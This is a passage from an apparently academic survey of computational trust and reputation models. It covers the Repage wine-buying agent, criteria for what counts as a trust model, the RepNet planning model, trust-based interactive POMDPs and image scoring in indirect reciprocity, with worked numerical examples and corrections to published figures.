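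### Trusting because of a reputation, or despite it

Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe trusting someone despite a bad reputation and the opposite case, "I trust you because of your good reputation". In the latter case the speaker relies on what others say, whereas someone who trusts despite a bad reputation has private knowledge, perhaps from earlier dealings, that outweighs the reputation. A reputation can therefore be a reason for trust, but a bad one does not rule trust out.

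The large order shows that someone can have a good reputation and still not be trusted. Suppose the buyer's estimate of 0.8 rests entirely on the seller's excellent reputation. The buyer believes what people say but still will not prepay 1,000, because it cannot afford the loss. Its reliability trust is fairly high, but it lacks decision trust. A good reputation may not produce even reliability trust if the seller has cheated the buyer before or the buyer suspects that the praise is fake.

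Trust and reputation are more closely related under Herzig and colleagues' definitions. Both attribute the same properties to a target, but trust is one agent's attitude and reputation is a group's. A member can therefore trust a target that has a bad reputation in the group only if the group can believe something that not every member believes.

### What software has to lose

A simple purchasing program can arguably be willing to be vulnerable to a seller, even though it has no money of its own and does not suffer when cheated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a truster risks at least that the other party will fail to do what the truster depends on it to do. A program can run that risk if it has a goal that it cannot reach without the seller. This fits Castelfranchi and Falcone's requirement that a truster have goals, and it does not require feelings.

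The money belongs to the program's owner, and losing it affects the program's choices only if the designer includes the loss in the program's objective. For the order that costs 100 and is worth 125, a program that maximises the owner's average gain prepays only when its estimate *p* is above 0.8. If the designer instead gives the program a reward of 25 for each delivery and forgets to subtract lost payments, its expected reward is 25*p*. This is positive for any *p* above zero, so the program would prepay even when *p* is 0.1 and the seller is expected to cheat nine times out of ten. The program would look extremely trusting to an observer, although it has almost nothing at stake and its owner is exposed to losses they never agreed to.

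The vulnerability that Mayer and colleagues had in mind is therefore mostly the owner's. Two owners could run the same program with the same estimates but set different limits on how much it may risk and at what odds. Those limits are the program's closest equivalent to a willingness to be vulnerable.

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, so the buyer risks only its time and the profit it hoped for. The buyer may still think that the seller would deliver with probability 0.8 without escrow, so its reliability trust has not changed. But if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, paying into escrow requires very little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that beyond some point, the more a truster monitors and constrains the other party, the less it trusts. Castelfranchi and Falcone disagree that such safeguards replace trust. In their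 view, the buyer needs less trust in the seller because it trusts the surrounding arrangements more. Their description is the most useful for a designer, because an escrow service can also fail or cheat, and the program needs to estimate how likely that is.

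## A wine-buying agent that keeps image and reputation apart until it forms a belief

Repage leaves the choice of seller to the rest of the agent, which Pinyol and colleagues designed. Their example, an agent that orders wine for a small restaurant, is detailed enough to check by hand.

### From evaluations to a purchase

The agent follows a common design called BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions. It has beliefs about what each purchase would bring and desires of different strengths, and it derives its intentions from both. Beliefs, desires and intentions each have a module with its own logic, and further modules handle planning, communication and Repage. Fixed rules pass statements between modules. For example, when Repage revises an image, the agent withdraws every belief it derived from the old one.

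The belief module holds three kinds of statement about an action such as buying from a seller called Bob. An E statement gives the probability of an outcome according to the agent's image of Bob, an S statement gives it according to Bob's reputation, and a B statement gives the probability that the agent believes. Only B statements affect what the agent does. If the image gives an outcome the probability *p_E* and the reputation gives it *p_S*, the agent believes it with probability

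*h*(*p_E*, *p_S*) = (*δ_E* *p_E* + *δ_S* *p_S*) / (*δ_E* + *δ_S*),

where *δ_E* and *δ_S* are the weights of image and reputation. The choice of weights produces five classes of agent.

| Class | Weights | What the agent relies on |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | *δ_E* ≠ 0, *δ_S* = 0 | Image only |
| H2 | *δ_E* = 0, *δ_S* ≠ 0 | Reputation only |
| H3 | *δ_E* = *δ_S* ≠ 0 | Both equally |
| H4 | *δ_E* > *δ_S* | Mainly image |
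| H5 | *δ_E* < *δ_S* | Mainly reputation |

The published condition for H2 differs from the one above because it repeats the condition for H1. This must be a misprint, since an agent that followed it would ignore reputation. *Milking the Reputation Cow* (Pinyol Catadau, 2011), by the same lead author, contains the same line.

An agent can weight image and reputation differently for different aspects of a seller. For example, a robot with faulty sensors might rely on reputation for the quality of goods and on its own image for delivery times. The agent treats these aspects as independent, so if it gives Bob a 0.9 chance of sending good or very good products and a 0.5 chance of delivering within five days, it gives him a 0.45 chance of doing both. The independence assumption is doubtful because a merchant who sends whatever is in stock may deliver quickly but send bad products.

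To find the strength of an intention, the agent multiplies the strength of a desire by the probability that the purchase would satisfy it. It then subtracts the strength of each thing it wants to avoid, multiplied by the probability that the purchase would cause it. If the result is negative, the agent sets the strength to zero. It carries out its strongest intention.

### Five orders of wine

The agent starts with these desires.

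| Outcome | Strength |
|---|---|
| Excellent wine for less than 1,350 | +0.9 |
| Good wine for less than 800 | +0.9 |
| Any wine | +0.7 |
| Poor wine | −1 |
| Average wine | −0.8 |
| Delivery after 11 days or more | −0.5 |
| Delivery after 6 to 10 days | −0.4 |

Charlie charges 400, Bob 900, Alice 1,000 and Debra 1,300. Pinyol and colleagues state a budget of 1,350 but use 1,100 in their calculations, which is why the agent can't afford Debra. Some of their published strengths also don't follow from the desires in the table. The strengths below are corrected and lead to the same choices.

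At first the agent belongs to class H1 and knows nothing about any seller. It gives each of four qualities a probability of 0.25 and each of five delivery times 0.2. Its intention to get any wine from Charlie has a strength of

0.7 − (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.07,

and Alice and Bob come out the same. It picks Charlie at random. The wine arrives within a day but is not very good.

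By the second order, the agent has heard gossip about Charlie and Alice, which it stores but does not use. It now rules Charlie out based on its own image of him, so it chooses at random between Alice and Bob. It picks Alice, whose wine is mostly excellent but slow to arrive. It buys from her again for the third order, with a strength of 0.275.

Then the restaurant agrees to host a banquet in less than 12 days. Wine that arrives within a day is now worth 0.9, late delivery is worse than before, and poor or average wine counts for only −0.2. Charlie is the only seller with a strength above zero, at 0.095. The agent's opinion of him has not improved, but it now puts more value on fast delivery, which he is good at.

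After the banquet, the agent returns to its old desires, and Alice goes on holiday. People are saying that Bob and Debra sell excellent wine. The earlier gossip roughly matched the agent's own experience, so it switches to class H2 and believes only reputations. It buys from Bob with a strength of 0.685. The published figure is 0.565 because the calculation still uses the banquet's stronger dislike of late delivery. The wine turns out to be average.

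The agent would have bought from Bob even if it had still ignored the gossip, because Alice was away, Debra was too expensive and Charlie's wine was bad. Reputation only increased the strength of that choice about tenfold, from 0.07.

### Bob's wine under different weights

The agent has now recorded a disappointing order from Bob, but his reputation is still excellent. It moves to class H4, with a weight of 7 for image and 3 for reputation.

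| | Poor | Average | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reputation | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Belief | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.155 | 0.355 |

For excellent wine, the calculation is (7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.355. Pinyol and colleagues note that all four beliefs are fairly close to 0.25, which they find sensible because the two sources contradict each other. But the agent also assigned 0.25 to each quality when it knew nothing about Bob. Now it has strong evidence on both sides and good reason to find out which is right. The E and S statements are still in memory and would reveal the conflict, but the rule that forms intentions does not use them.

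With these beliefs, Bob's strength is 0.096, and the agent buys from Alice, who is back. Other weights would have changed the choice. The published probabilities for the reputation of Alice's wine add up to only 0.9, so the next table adds the missing 0.1 to "good". Nobody has gossiped about her delivery times, so the table assigns them equal probabilities, as Repage does when information is missing.

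| Weight of image : reputation | Bob | Alice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 0 | 0.275 | Alice |
| 7 : 3 | 0.096 | 0.225 | Alice |
| 1 : 1 | 0.220 | 0.235 | Alice, narrowly |
| 3 : 7 | 0.344 | 0.245 | Bob |
| 0 : 1 | 0.685 | 0.260 | Bob |

At equal weights, Bob would win if the missing tenth went under "poor" instead.

As reputation gains weight, Alice's strength first falls and then rises, even though the gossip about her wine is less favourable than the agent's own experience. It rises because there is no gossip about her deliveries. The agent's image of her is that she delivers slowly, but the agent averages this image with a reputation that makes all delivery times equally likely, so she seems faster than she is. A better rule would leave the image unchanged when there is no gossip.

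In the last case the budget rises to 2,000, which makes Debra affordable. The agent has never bought from her, but her reputation is perfect. With weights of 7 and 3, she scores 0.259 against Alice's 0.225, so the agent buys from her. An agent that relied on its images alone would give Debra 0.07 and stay with Alice, even with the larger budget.

### Setting the weights

Pinyol and colleagues admit that a designer can rarely choose good weights in advance, because doing so requires precise knowledge of the society where the agent will operate. Pinyol Catadau therefore tested an agent that adjusts the weights as it operates.

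The simulated market had one buyer, ten sellers and five informants. In each turn, every informant sent the buyer one message about a seller's reputation, and the buyer made one purchase. When all the informants were honest, a buyer that believed only reputations was significantly more satisfied by the tenth turn than one that believed only its images. When all of them lied, the reputation-only buyer was significantly less satisfied almost from the start. A buyer that adjusted its beliefs gave reputation more weight when its images and the sellers' reputations agreed, and less when they differed. Its satisfaction came close to the best possible in both markets.

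Both markets were easy cases for this method because the liars reported values as far from the truth as possible, so a few purchases exposed them. The buyer also used one weight for all gossip. An informant that told the truth about nine sellers and lied about the tenth would keep that weight high, and the buyer would believe the lie until it bought from the tenth seller.

### Does gossip change the agent's beliefs or only its choices?

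In Conte and Paolucci's theory, reputation matters mostly when an agent decides how to act. Typically, the agent consults a seller's reputation only if it has no image of that seller, and doing so does not change its beliefs about the seller. In the wine-buying agent, reputation does change those beliefs. Pinyol and colleagues note this difference but do not discuss its consequences.

The two approaches can lead to different orders. Suppose Alice is away again and the budget is back to 1,100. An agent that follows the theory ignores gossip about sellers it knows, so it disregards Bob's reputation because it has an image of him. Bob and Charlie then both have a strength of zero, so it orders nothing. The wine agent with weights of 7 and 3 buys from Bob. With a budget of 2,000, both agents buy from Debra, but the one that follows the theory relies heavily on gossip about strangers. It has no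 image of Debra to dilute her reputation, so its intention has a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.259.

These differences come from how much each agent relies on reputation, not from whether reputation enters its beliefs. A designer could leave the agent's beliefs alone and apply the 7-to-3 average only when the agent chooses a seller, and the agent would place the same orders.

Whether the agent mixes gossip into its beliefs would also affect its behaviour wherever else it used them. If another restaurant asks about Bob's wine and the agent's beliefs come only from its image, it answers that the wine has a 70% chance of being poor or average. If it has already mixed in the gossip, it answers 49% and presents other people's talk as its own judgement. The other restaurant could then count the same talk twice, as with pooled ratings. The wine agent can avoid this by answering from its E statements,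 but its design does not cover what it tells others.

The logic also changes what an image is. After the disappointing order, an agent of class H2 has an image that gives Bob a 10% chance of sending excellent wine, but it believes that the chance is 95%. The theory's definition of an image rules out such a difference between an agent's image and its belief. In the logic, "image" means a summary of certain kinds of evidence, which moves some way from distinguishing image and reputation by content towards distinguishing them by source.

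An agent that only buys wine can reasonably let gossip change its beliefs. Gossip that has proved accurate is evidence about the wine, and it would be odd for the agent to act on that evidence while refusing to believe it. An agent that also gives advice has more reason to keep gossip out of its opinions.

### Which models are models of trust?

Pinyol and colleagues say that trust "emerges" when the wine agent decides to deal with someone, and that it consists of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind the decision. The agent does not store a value for trust. From this they conclude that a model is a trust model only if it specifies how the agent decides whom to deal with, so a model that only computes scores does not qualify, even if its designers call the scores trust.

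They were objecting to a 2005 survey in which Sabater and Sierra had sorted models into trust models and reputation models. That division, they argue, rests on no objective fact, only on what each model's authors call it. (Sabater-Mir is an author of both the survey and the objection.)

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir apply their own criterion to thirteen models, most of which appeared in earlier sections. Of the others, AFRAS describes a reputation as a fuzzy set, which is wider when the agent is less certain. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes's model counts experiences in four grades, from very trustworthy to very untrustworthy, and reports the most common grade. Yu and Singh's model sets a threshold above which a partner counts as trustworthy. The table compares the verdicts with the names that the models' designers use, as Pinyol and Sabater-Mir list them.

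| Does it specify a decision? | Called a trust model | Called a reputation model | Called both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Castelfranchi and Falcone; Marsh | Sen and Sajja | ForTrust; LIAR; Yu and Singh; the wine agent |
| Partly | | | ReGreT; FIRE |
| No | Schillo and colleagues | Repage; AFRAS | Abdul-Rahman and Hailes |

The criterion reverses the names of two models, Schillo and colleagues' and Sen and Sajja's. It also exposes a gap in ReGreT, which calculates a trust value and a reliability for each seller but has no rule for choosing between sellers when the two measures conflict. For example, one seller may have a trust value of 0.6 with a reliability of 1, and another a trust value of 0.8 with a reliability of 0.4.

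However, the criterion depends on how much of an agent a paper describes, not on its concept of trust. Adding the instruction "choose the seller with the best score" to AFRAS would make it a trust model without changing its evaluations. The classification of FIRE shows how arbitrary this can be. Pinyol and colleagues say that FIRE lacks an explicit decision mechanism, but the agents in Huynh and colleagues' experiments had a rule for choosing providers.

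A decision to deal with someone is also weak evidence of trust. In the first wine order, the agent knew nothing about Charlie, expected poor or average wine half the time and picked him at random. It is more natural to say that the agent took a chance because it needed wine, but by the criterion it began to trust Charlie at that moment. Between the sixth and seventh orders, the agent's budget rose but its beliefs about Debra stayed the same. If trust requires a decision to rely on her, she gained the agent's trust because it had more money.

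Someone who sees trust as a decision could accept this about Debra, since what an agent can afford affects what it is willing to risk. It is harder to reconcile with ForTrust, the project behind Herzig and colleagues' logic, which passes the test. Their dispositional trust exists between orders, when the agent has nothing to decide.

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's review, printed in 2013, keeps the criterion and calls it an "objective definition" of trust. It extends the table from thirteen models to eighteen and leaves the original verdicts on trust unchanged. Four of the five new models meet the criterion, including one that Mui and colleagues present as a reputation model. The fifth, which Esfandiari and Chandrasekharan call a trust model, fails because it does not specify how to combine its different kinds of trust into a choice.

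The review also gives a stricter version of the test, in which a model passes only if it has a well-defined procedure for selecting the best partner for the agent's current goals. ForTrust still passes, but its definitions give no way to choose between two sellers that both qualify as trusted. The definition is objective in that it does not depend on what a model's designers call the model, but applying it still takes judgement.

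Besides trust, both tables rate whether a model represents mental states, whether it explains its calculations and whether it suits many settings. The wine agent is the only model that meets all four criteria, which is unsurprising because its designers chose them. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir also classify it inconsistently. They list it as a model of both trust and reputation in the part of their review that sorts models by what their designers claim, but later remark that its designers, themselves included, "do not talk about trust".

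## RepNet: a planning model that names all three notions and computes two

The wine-buying agent chooses one order at a time and ignores what the merchants think of it. An agent in RepNet, the 2018 model by Rens and colleagues, plans several steps ahead and must consider its own standing, because others may refuse to deal with it. Rens and colleagues define image, reputation and trust separately, but they give formulas only for image and reputation.

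### Planning with a reputation to lose

RepNet extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The world is in one of several states, and each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. The agent cannot see the state directly, so it gives each state a probability and revises it as it observes more. Suppose a buyer thinks a seller is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and knows that honest sellers deliver 90% of the time and dishonest ones 40%. After one delivery, the probability that the seller is honest rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69. The agent uses these probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, giving less weight to later rewards.

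RepNet extends the POMDP, which normally describes a single agent, to a network of agents that all act at once. It replaces rewards with impacts, numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how much one agent's action helps or harms another. Some actions, such as offering a trade, are directed at a particular agent, and their outcome depends on the acting agent's reputation. In Rens and colleagues' example, an offer succeeds with probability 0.9 if the recipient rates the proposer at 0.6, and with probability 0.1 if the rating is −0.6.

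Each agent also keeps an image profile, a table of what it thinks every agent thinks of every other. In a network of four agents, the table has 16 entries, including each agent's opinion of itself. The entries are private guesses, so two agents' tables can differ.

### Where the definition of image comes from

Rens and colleagues define image as personal experience, reputation as images that have spread through a network, and trust as reputation plus other information about an agent's willingness to be vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues define trust similarly, but as the willingness itself rather than information about it.

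Rens and colleagues credit the link between image and direct experience to Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book and to the paper on the wine agent, but the wine agent paper does not support the link. In Pinyol and colleagues' account of the book, an image can come from any source, and Repage's images include informants' opinions. The attribution fits Conte and Paolucci's 2017 chapter with Giardini better, since one of its definitions ties image to direct experience or observation.

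Rens and colleagues also say they follow Pinyol and colleagues in treating reputation as a group's combined image of an agent. In Conte and Paolucci's theory, that combination would still be an image, so RepNet uses both terms differently from the theory its paper cites for them.

### How images are estimated and updated

Here, Img*_g*(*h*, *i*) is agent *i*'s image of agent *h*, as agent *g* sees it. The target comes before the evaluator because RepNet's formulas for image and reputation require that order, although Rens and colleagues' list of definitions reverses it.

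If *g* knows what state everyone is in, its current estimate of *i*'s image of *h* is

Σ*ₐ* [*δ* *Pᵢ*(*a*) *I*(*h*, *i*, *a*) + (1 − *δ*) *P_h*(*a*) *I*(*i*, *h*, *a*)].

*Pᵢ*(*a*) is the probability *g* assigns to *i* taking action *a*, and *I*(*h*, *i*, *a*) is the impact on *h* when *i* takes it. The part weighted by *δ* measures how *i* treats *h*, and the rest measures how *h* treats *i*. When *g* is unsure of the states, it averages over them.

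Suppose the buyer thinks that the seller sends its friend good wine with probability 0.8, which has an impact of 0.5 on her, and cheats her with probability 0.2, which has an impact of −1. The average impact on her is 0.2. She always pays promptly, which has an impact of 0.6 on the seller. With *δ* = 0.5, her image of the seller is 0.4.

Her prompt payment is reasonable evidence of what she thinks of the seller, since people tend to be good to those they like. But the buyer uses the same formula for its own image of the seller, so with the same figures, its own prompt payments would raise that image from 0.2 to 0.4. The buyer should not have to study its own behaviour to find out how good the seller is.

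The formula contains no record of past deals. Experience affects the result only through the action probabilities, which an agent learns from its observations. The buyer can therefore assign its friend an image of a merchant the friend has never met, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of image as personal experience.

At each step, the agent uses the estimate to update the image it has stored. Let *r* be the stored image, *x* the new estimate and *α* a learning rate. Rens and colleagues propose two rules. Their "difference update" changes *r* to

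*r* + *α*(1 − *r*)*x* if *x* ≥ 0, and *r* + *α*(1 + *r*)*x* if *x* < 0.

Their "saturation update" changes it to *r* + *αx* and limits the result to between −1 and 1. The table starts from an image of 0 and uses *α* = 0.5.

| | Difference update | Saturation update |
|---|---|---|
| After four steps with an impact of 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| After one further step with an impact of −1 | −0.03 | 0.5 |
| After two such steps | −0.52 | 0 |

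Rens and colleagues correctly say that an agent has to earn a high image under the difference update, since the image approaches 1 only gradually. Their formula makes such an image more sensitive to occasional out-of-character behaviour, although they say it is less sensitive. When an agent with an image near 1 does something harmful, the difference update lowers its image almost twice as much as the saturation update does. A designer who chose the difference update to make agents forgiving would get agents that sharply lower their image of a good partner after one lapse.

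Both rules also combine how good an agent is and how long it has been good into one value. If a mediocre seller's expected impact stays at 0.1, its image under the difference update passes 0.9 after 45 steps and keeps rising towards 1. An excellent seller with an expected impact of 0.9 reaches that level in four steps, but eventually the buyer can hardly tell the two apart. ReGreT and FIRE average their ratings, so their values for these sellers would stay near 0.1 and 0.9.

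### A seller's reputation in a network of four

RepNet computes the reputation of *h*, according to *g*, as

Rep*_g*(*h*) = (1/*n*) × [Img*_g*(*h*, *g*) + Σ*_{i≠g}* Img*_g*(*h*, *i*) × Img*_g*(*i*, *g*)],

where *n* is the number of agents in the network. The evaluator's own image of the target counts in full. It multiplies everyone else's image of the target by its own image of that agent.

The conference paper by Rens and colleagues refers readers to a technical report for a four-agent trading example, and that report refers them to a full version, so the figures below are invented. The buyer likes the seller and the friend but dislikes a rival buyer.

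| Agent | Its image of the seller | Buyer's image of the agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.6 | counts as 1 | 0.60 |
| Friend | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| Rival | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Seller | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 0.80, so the seller's reputation is 0.80 / 4 = 0.20. The last row, the seller's opinion of itself, is included because the sum as printed covers every agent except the buyer. Without that row, the reputation is 0.50 / 3 = 0.17.

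The difference is small here, but the term has an odd effect because the image formula defines an agent's opinion of itself as the expected impact of its actions on itself. A seller that profits from cheating strangers therefore has a good opinion of itself, and if the buyer likes the seller, those profits improve the seller's reputation.

In the rival's row, the rival's poor image of the seller counts in the seller's favour because the buyer dislikes the rival. Rens and colleagues explain that an agent with a negative image is treated as deliberately misleading, so the evaluator believes the opposite of what it proclaims. That could make sense for a known liar, although Repage is more cautious and disregards one. But agents in RepNet do not proclaim anything and cannot ask one another for opinions. They learn about reputations only through observation. The buyer inferred the rival's opinion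 by watching the rival and the seller treat each other badly, so the rival's dishonesty gives the buyer no reason to reverse that opinion. If the seller really did cheat the rival, RepNet counts evidence of that cheating in the seller's favour.

No opinion passes from one agent to another, which also conflicts with the definition of reputation as images that have spread through the network. The formula doesn't separate reputation from image by source either, because the buyer's own image is the largest item in the sum. ReGreT's final value, which Sabater called trust, similarly includes direct trust. In content, RepNet is closer to Conte and Paolucci than its definitions suggest, because the buyer's entry for what its friend thinks is a meta-belief. But the buyer uses that entry as evidence for its own evaluation of the seller, and it has no way to record talk that nobody believes.

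A seller with a reputation near zero may be new, well known and average, or good to some agents and bad to others. Rens and colleagues acknowledge that they do not distinguish an unknown agent from an average one. A reputation can also approach zero because the network grows. If 96 strangers join and the buyer has no opinion of them, they add nothing to the sum but raise *n* to 100. The seller's reputation then falls from 0.20 to 0.008, although no one has learnt anything new about the seller. ReGreT and FIRE avoid much of this confusion by storing a measure of reliability with each value.

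To plan a trade offer to the seller, the buyer also needs its own reputation. RepNet's definitions call for the buyer's standing with the seller, but the formula for updating the buyer's beliefs uses its reputation across the whole network. Suppose the buyer thinks that the seller rates it at −0.6, the friend at 0.9 and the rival at −0.8. Weighted by the buyer's images of them, these opinions average (−0.36 + 0.45 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.16, leaving out the buyer's opinion of itself. If the chance of success rises evenly between the two values in Rens and colleagues' illustration, the buyer expects its offer to succeed 61% of the time, when it should expect 10% given how it thinks the seller rates it.

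### The cost of looking ahead

Planning in an ordinary POMDP already takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider every action, every observation that might follow, and then every action after that. With five actions and three possible observations, each extra step of planning multiplies the work by 15, so planning six steps ahead takes 3,375 times as long as planning three.

A RepNet agent must also update its action probabilities, its image profile and its beliefs about every agent's state at each point in this tree. For *A* actions, *O* observations, *S* states, *n* agents and *k* steps, Rens and colleagues put the order of the cost at

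*A*^(*k*+1) × *O*^*k* × *S*² × *n* × (*A* + *n*),

against *A*^*k* × *O*^*k* × *S*² for an ordinary POMDP. They state that RepNet is *A*(*A* + *n*) times as costly, but dividing one expression by the other gives *An*(*A* + *n*). With five actions and four agents, the factor is 180 and not 45. These are orders of growth rather than exact running times, but either way the number of steps matters far more than the bookkeeping for reputations. Rens and colleagues themselves call the algorithm "highly intractable".

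### RepNet two years later

One of RepNet's creators later revised it with a new co-author. In *Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents*, Maoujoud and Rens (2020) report that the original had mathematical inconsistencies and no working implementation. Their version assumes that agents can see the state of the world, and in their experiments it plans only three steps ahead. They set every agent's opinion of itself to 1, which removes the reward for profitable cheating but also makes the buyer's own image of the seller count twice. In the example above, the seller's reputation becomes 1.10 / 4 = 0.275.

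They also changed how agents learn from a refusal. When each action has a certain, visible result, Bayes' rule would convince a buyer after one refusal that the seller will never accept, and no later evidence could change the buyer's mind. Maoujoud and Rens add a small constant to each probability to prevent this. If acceptance and refusal are the only options and the buyer considered them equally likely, one refusal lowers the probability of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14.

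In one experiment, a seller refused all offers for 20 steps, accepted them for 60 and refused them again for the last 20. The buyer adapted noticeably faster when it took its own reputation into account. But the seller followed a fixed schedule, so the buyer's assumption that a good reputation would get its offers accepted was false. The buyer's reputation probably helped because it fell with each refusal and rose with each acceptance, which gave the buyer a second record of the seller's behavior.

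Another experiment had three agents, A, B and C, and A used RepNet. At first B refused A's offers while C accepted them, and A learnt to trade mostly with C. Then B and C swapped roles, and A switched to B. In the last third of the experiment, A only watched as B refused C's offers and C accepted B's. A's estimate of B's reputation fell and its estimate of C's rose, but A would still have preferred to trade with B.

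Maoujoud and Rens attribute this to their design. A's plans depended on its own reputation but not on anyone else's, and A learnt how likely B was to accept its offers only by making offers to B. The model therefore computed the reputations of possible partners but did not use them to choose a partner. Choosing partners is the main use of reputation in ReGreT, FIRE and the wine agent.

As a remedy, Maoujoud and Rens suggest making the outcome of an offer depend on the recipient's reputation too. In 2018, Rens and colleagues had said that this did not make sense, because the recipient's standing cannot change the effect of an action that the agent has already committed to. That argument overlooks that B's poor reputation is evidence that B will refuse, even though it does not cause the refusal.

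### What a trust layer could contain

Rens and colleagues mention that RepNet could have a "trust layer" but leave it to future work, and the 2020 version does not add one. Other planning models include something called trust, but in different places.

Several planning models extend the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. In an interactive POMDP, an agent models how others reason, including what they believe about its own beliefs. This nesting of beliefs could continue forever, so a designer limits its depth, and the agent may then fail to predict an opponent that reasons one level deeper. RepNet agents estimate what others are likely to do but do not model their reasoning, which keeps the model simpler.

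Seymour and Peterson (2009), in *Responding to Sneaky Agents in Multi-agent Domains*, added a trust rating to this framework to deal with agents that cooperate while the stakes are low and betray their partners when the stakes rise. Their example is an eBay seller that collects good ratings on cheap items, sells several expensive ones and disappears with the money. Each agent has a trust rating that affects what it values and can change over time. Other agents cannot see this rating, so they estimate it. After an unexpected observation, an agent predicts what it would have observed if the other were trustworthy and if it were not, then moves its estimate towards whichever prediction fits better.

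In the game used to demonstrate the model, two agents choose between two doors, one hiding a reward and the other a tiger. Each time they cooperate, the next reward doubles. An agent's trust rating is the number of times it will cooperate before it betrays its partner by opening the tiger's door. After a betrayal, the victim keeps playing but resets the game before the reward reaches the level at which it was betrayed. An agent that wants to regain trust can deliberately take a penalty. *The Trust-based Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Seymour, 2009) reports a separate simulation of a larger group, in which agents using the model earned 3.8 times the average reward of agents that kept a weighted record of past behaviour. The tests excluded communication and assumed that agents could not collude.

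Seymour and Peterson use "trust" for a property of the target that is usually called trustworthiness. Rens and colleagues compare it to their own image profile, but it ties an agent's reliability to the size of the temptation, which RepNet's images cannot do. Rens and colleagues admit that a reputation in RepNet applies in every situation, so the eBay seller's good reputation from fifty honest small sales would also apply to a large one. Seymour and Peterson's extra precision requires more states. By their formula, three possible trust ratings multiply the number by 27 for two agents and by about 1.6 million for four. RepNet avoids this growth by keeping its images outside the states.

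A planning agent can also aim to be trusted. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, 2018) describes a robot that treats a person's trust in it as a hidden part of the state. The robot infers this trust from the person's actions and can choose its own actions partly to change it. A RepNet agent similarly considers its own reputation before making an offer, but that reputation is an average over a network rather than the attitude of the person it is working with.

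Neither model represents the planning agent's own willingness to be vulnerable, which is what Rens and colleagues' definition of trust adds to reputation. Suppose a buyer can choose between a deal with a guaranteed impact of 0.1 and one with a 60% chance of an impact of 1 and a 40% chance of −1. The risky deal has an average impact of 0.2, so every RepNet agent takes it if nothing else depends on the choice. A more cautious buyer could hold the same images and compute the same reputations but refuse. To represent that buyer, a trust layer would need to limit acceptable losses or give large losses extra weight. However, RepNet is already a trust model by Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's criterion, because it specifies how an agent decides whom to deal with.

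## Image scores and gossip in models of cooperation

The agents in the earlier sections use images and reputations to find good partners. Biologists and game theorists use the same words, but to study why anyone helps a stranger who will never return the favour. One answer is that people who help others receive help later from third parties who know what they did. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" for this.

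Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. Two players meet at random, and one of them, the donor, can give the other, the recipient, a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. The donor loses nothing by refusing, so a donor who thinks only about this meeting refuses.

### Image scoring

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) give every player an image score that starts at 0. It rises by one each time the player helps and falls by one each time the player refuses. Receiving help does not change it. In the basic model, everyone knows everyone's score. Each player has a threshold *k* and helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*, so a player with a threshold of 0 helps newcomers but not those who have refused more often than they have helped.

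In one simulation, 100 players had 125 meetings per generation and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1 to the donor. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. In a cooperative population, players who help everyone do as well as those who discriminate, so their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors, who never help, then exploit them.

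A simpler version of the model shows when discriminators do better than defectors. A player's score is good after helping and bad after refusing, and a donor knows the recipient's score with probability *q*. Discriminators help recipients whose score is good or unknown. Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by 2 and raises the recipient's by 10, and all players are discriminators except one defector. With one turn in each role, a discriminator gains 10 as recipient and loses 2 as donor, for a net gain of 8. The defector loses nothing as donor, but once its score is bad, only donors who do not know the score help it. Its expected gain is then 10(1 − *q*), which is less than 8 when *q* is greater than 0.2.

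| Chance of knowing a score | Discriminator's gain | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 |

In general, the discriminator does better when *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to

*q* > *c*/*b*.

Players must also live long enough for a bad score to hurt them. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds has to exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). In the example, this threshold is 2.3 rounds if *q* is 0.5 and 9 if *q* is 0.25.

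Like RepNet's agents, players in some of the simulations considered their own standing. They helped in less than 0.1% of meetings when they looked only at their own scores, but in 55 to 80% when they also considered the recipient's score, depending on the rule and on how much they could see. Concern for one's own reputation therefore produced cooperation only when donors also refused to help players with bad scores.

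### A score that other authors would call reputation

Nowak and Sigmund call the score an image, but in the basic model it is a public record of how a player has treated others, and a donor may never have met the recipient. Nowak and Sigmund write that discriminators "use the experience of others", so an author who distinguishes image from reputation by source would call the score a reputation. Under the distinction by content, it is closer to an image, because donors take it at face value. Giardini and colleagues use the term "centralized image" for the scores on online markets, and it also fits this score fairly well.

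In an extended version of the model, only the recipient and some randomly chosen onlookers learn what the donor did. Each player keeps a private score for every other player, based on what it has seen, and these scores can differ. "Image" therefore fits both distinctions here, as long as experience includes observation, although the original version uses the same word for a public record.

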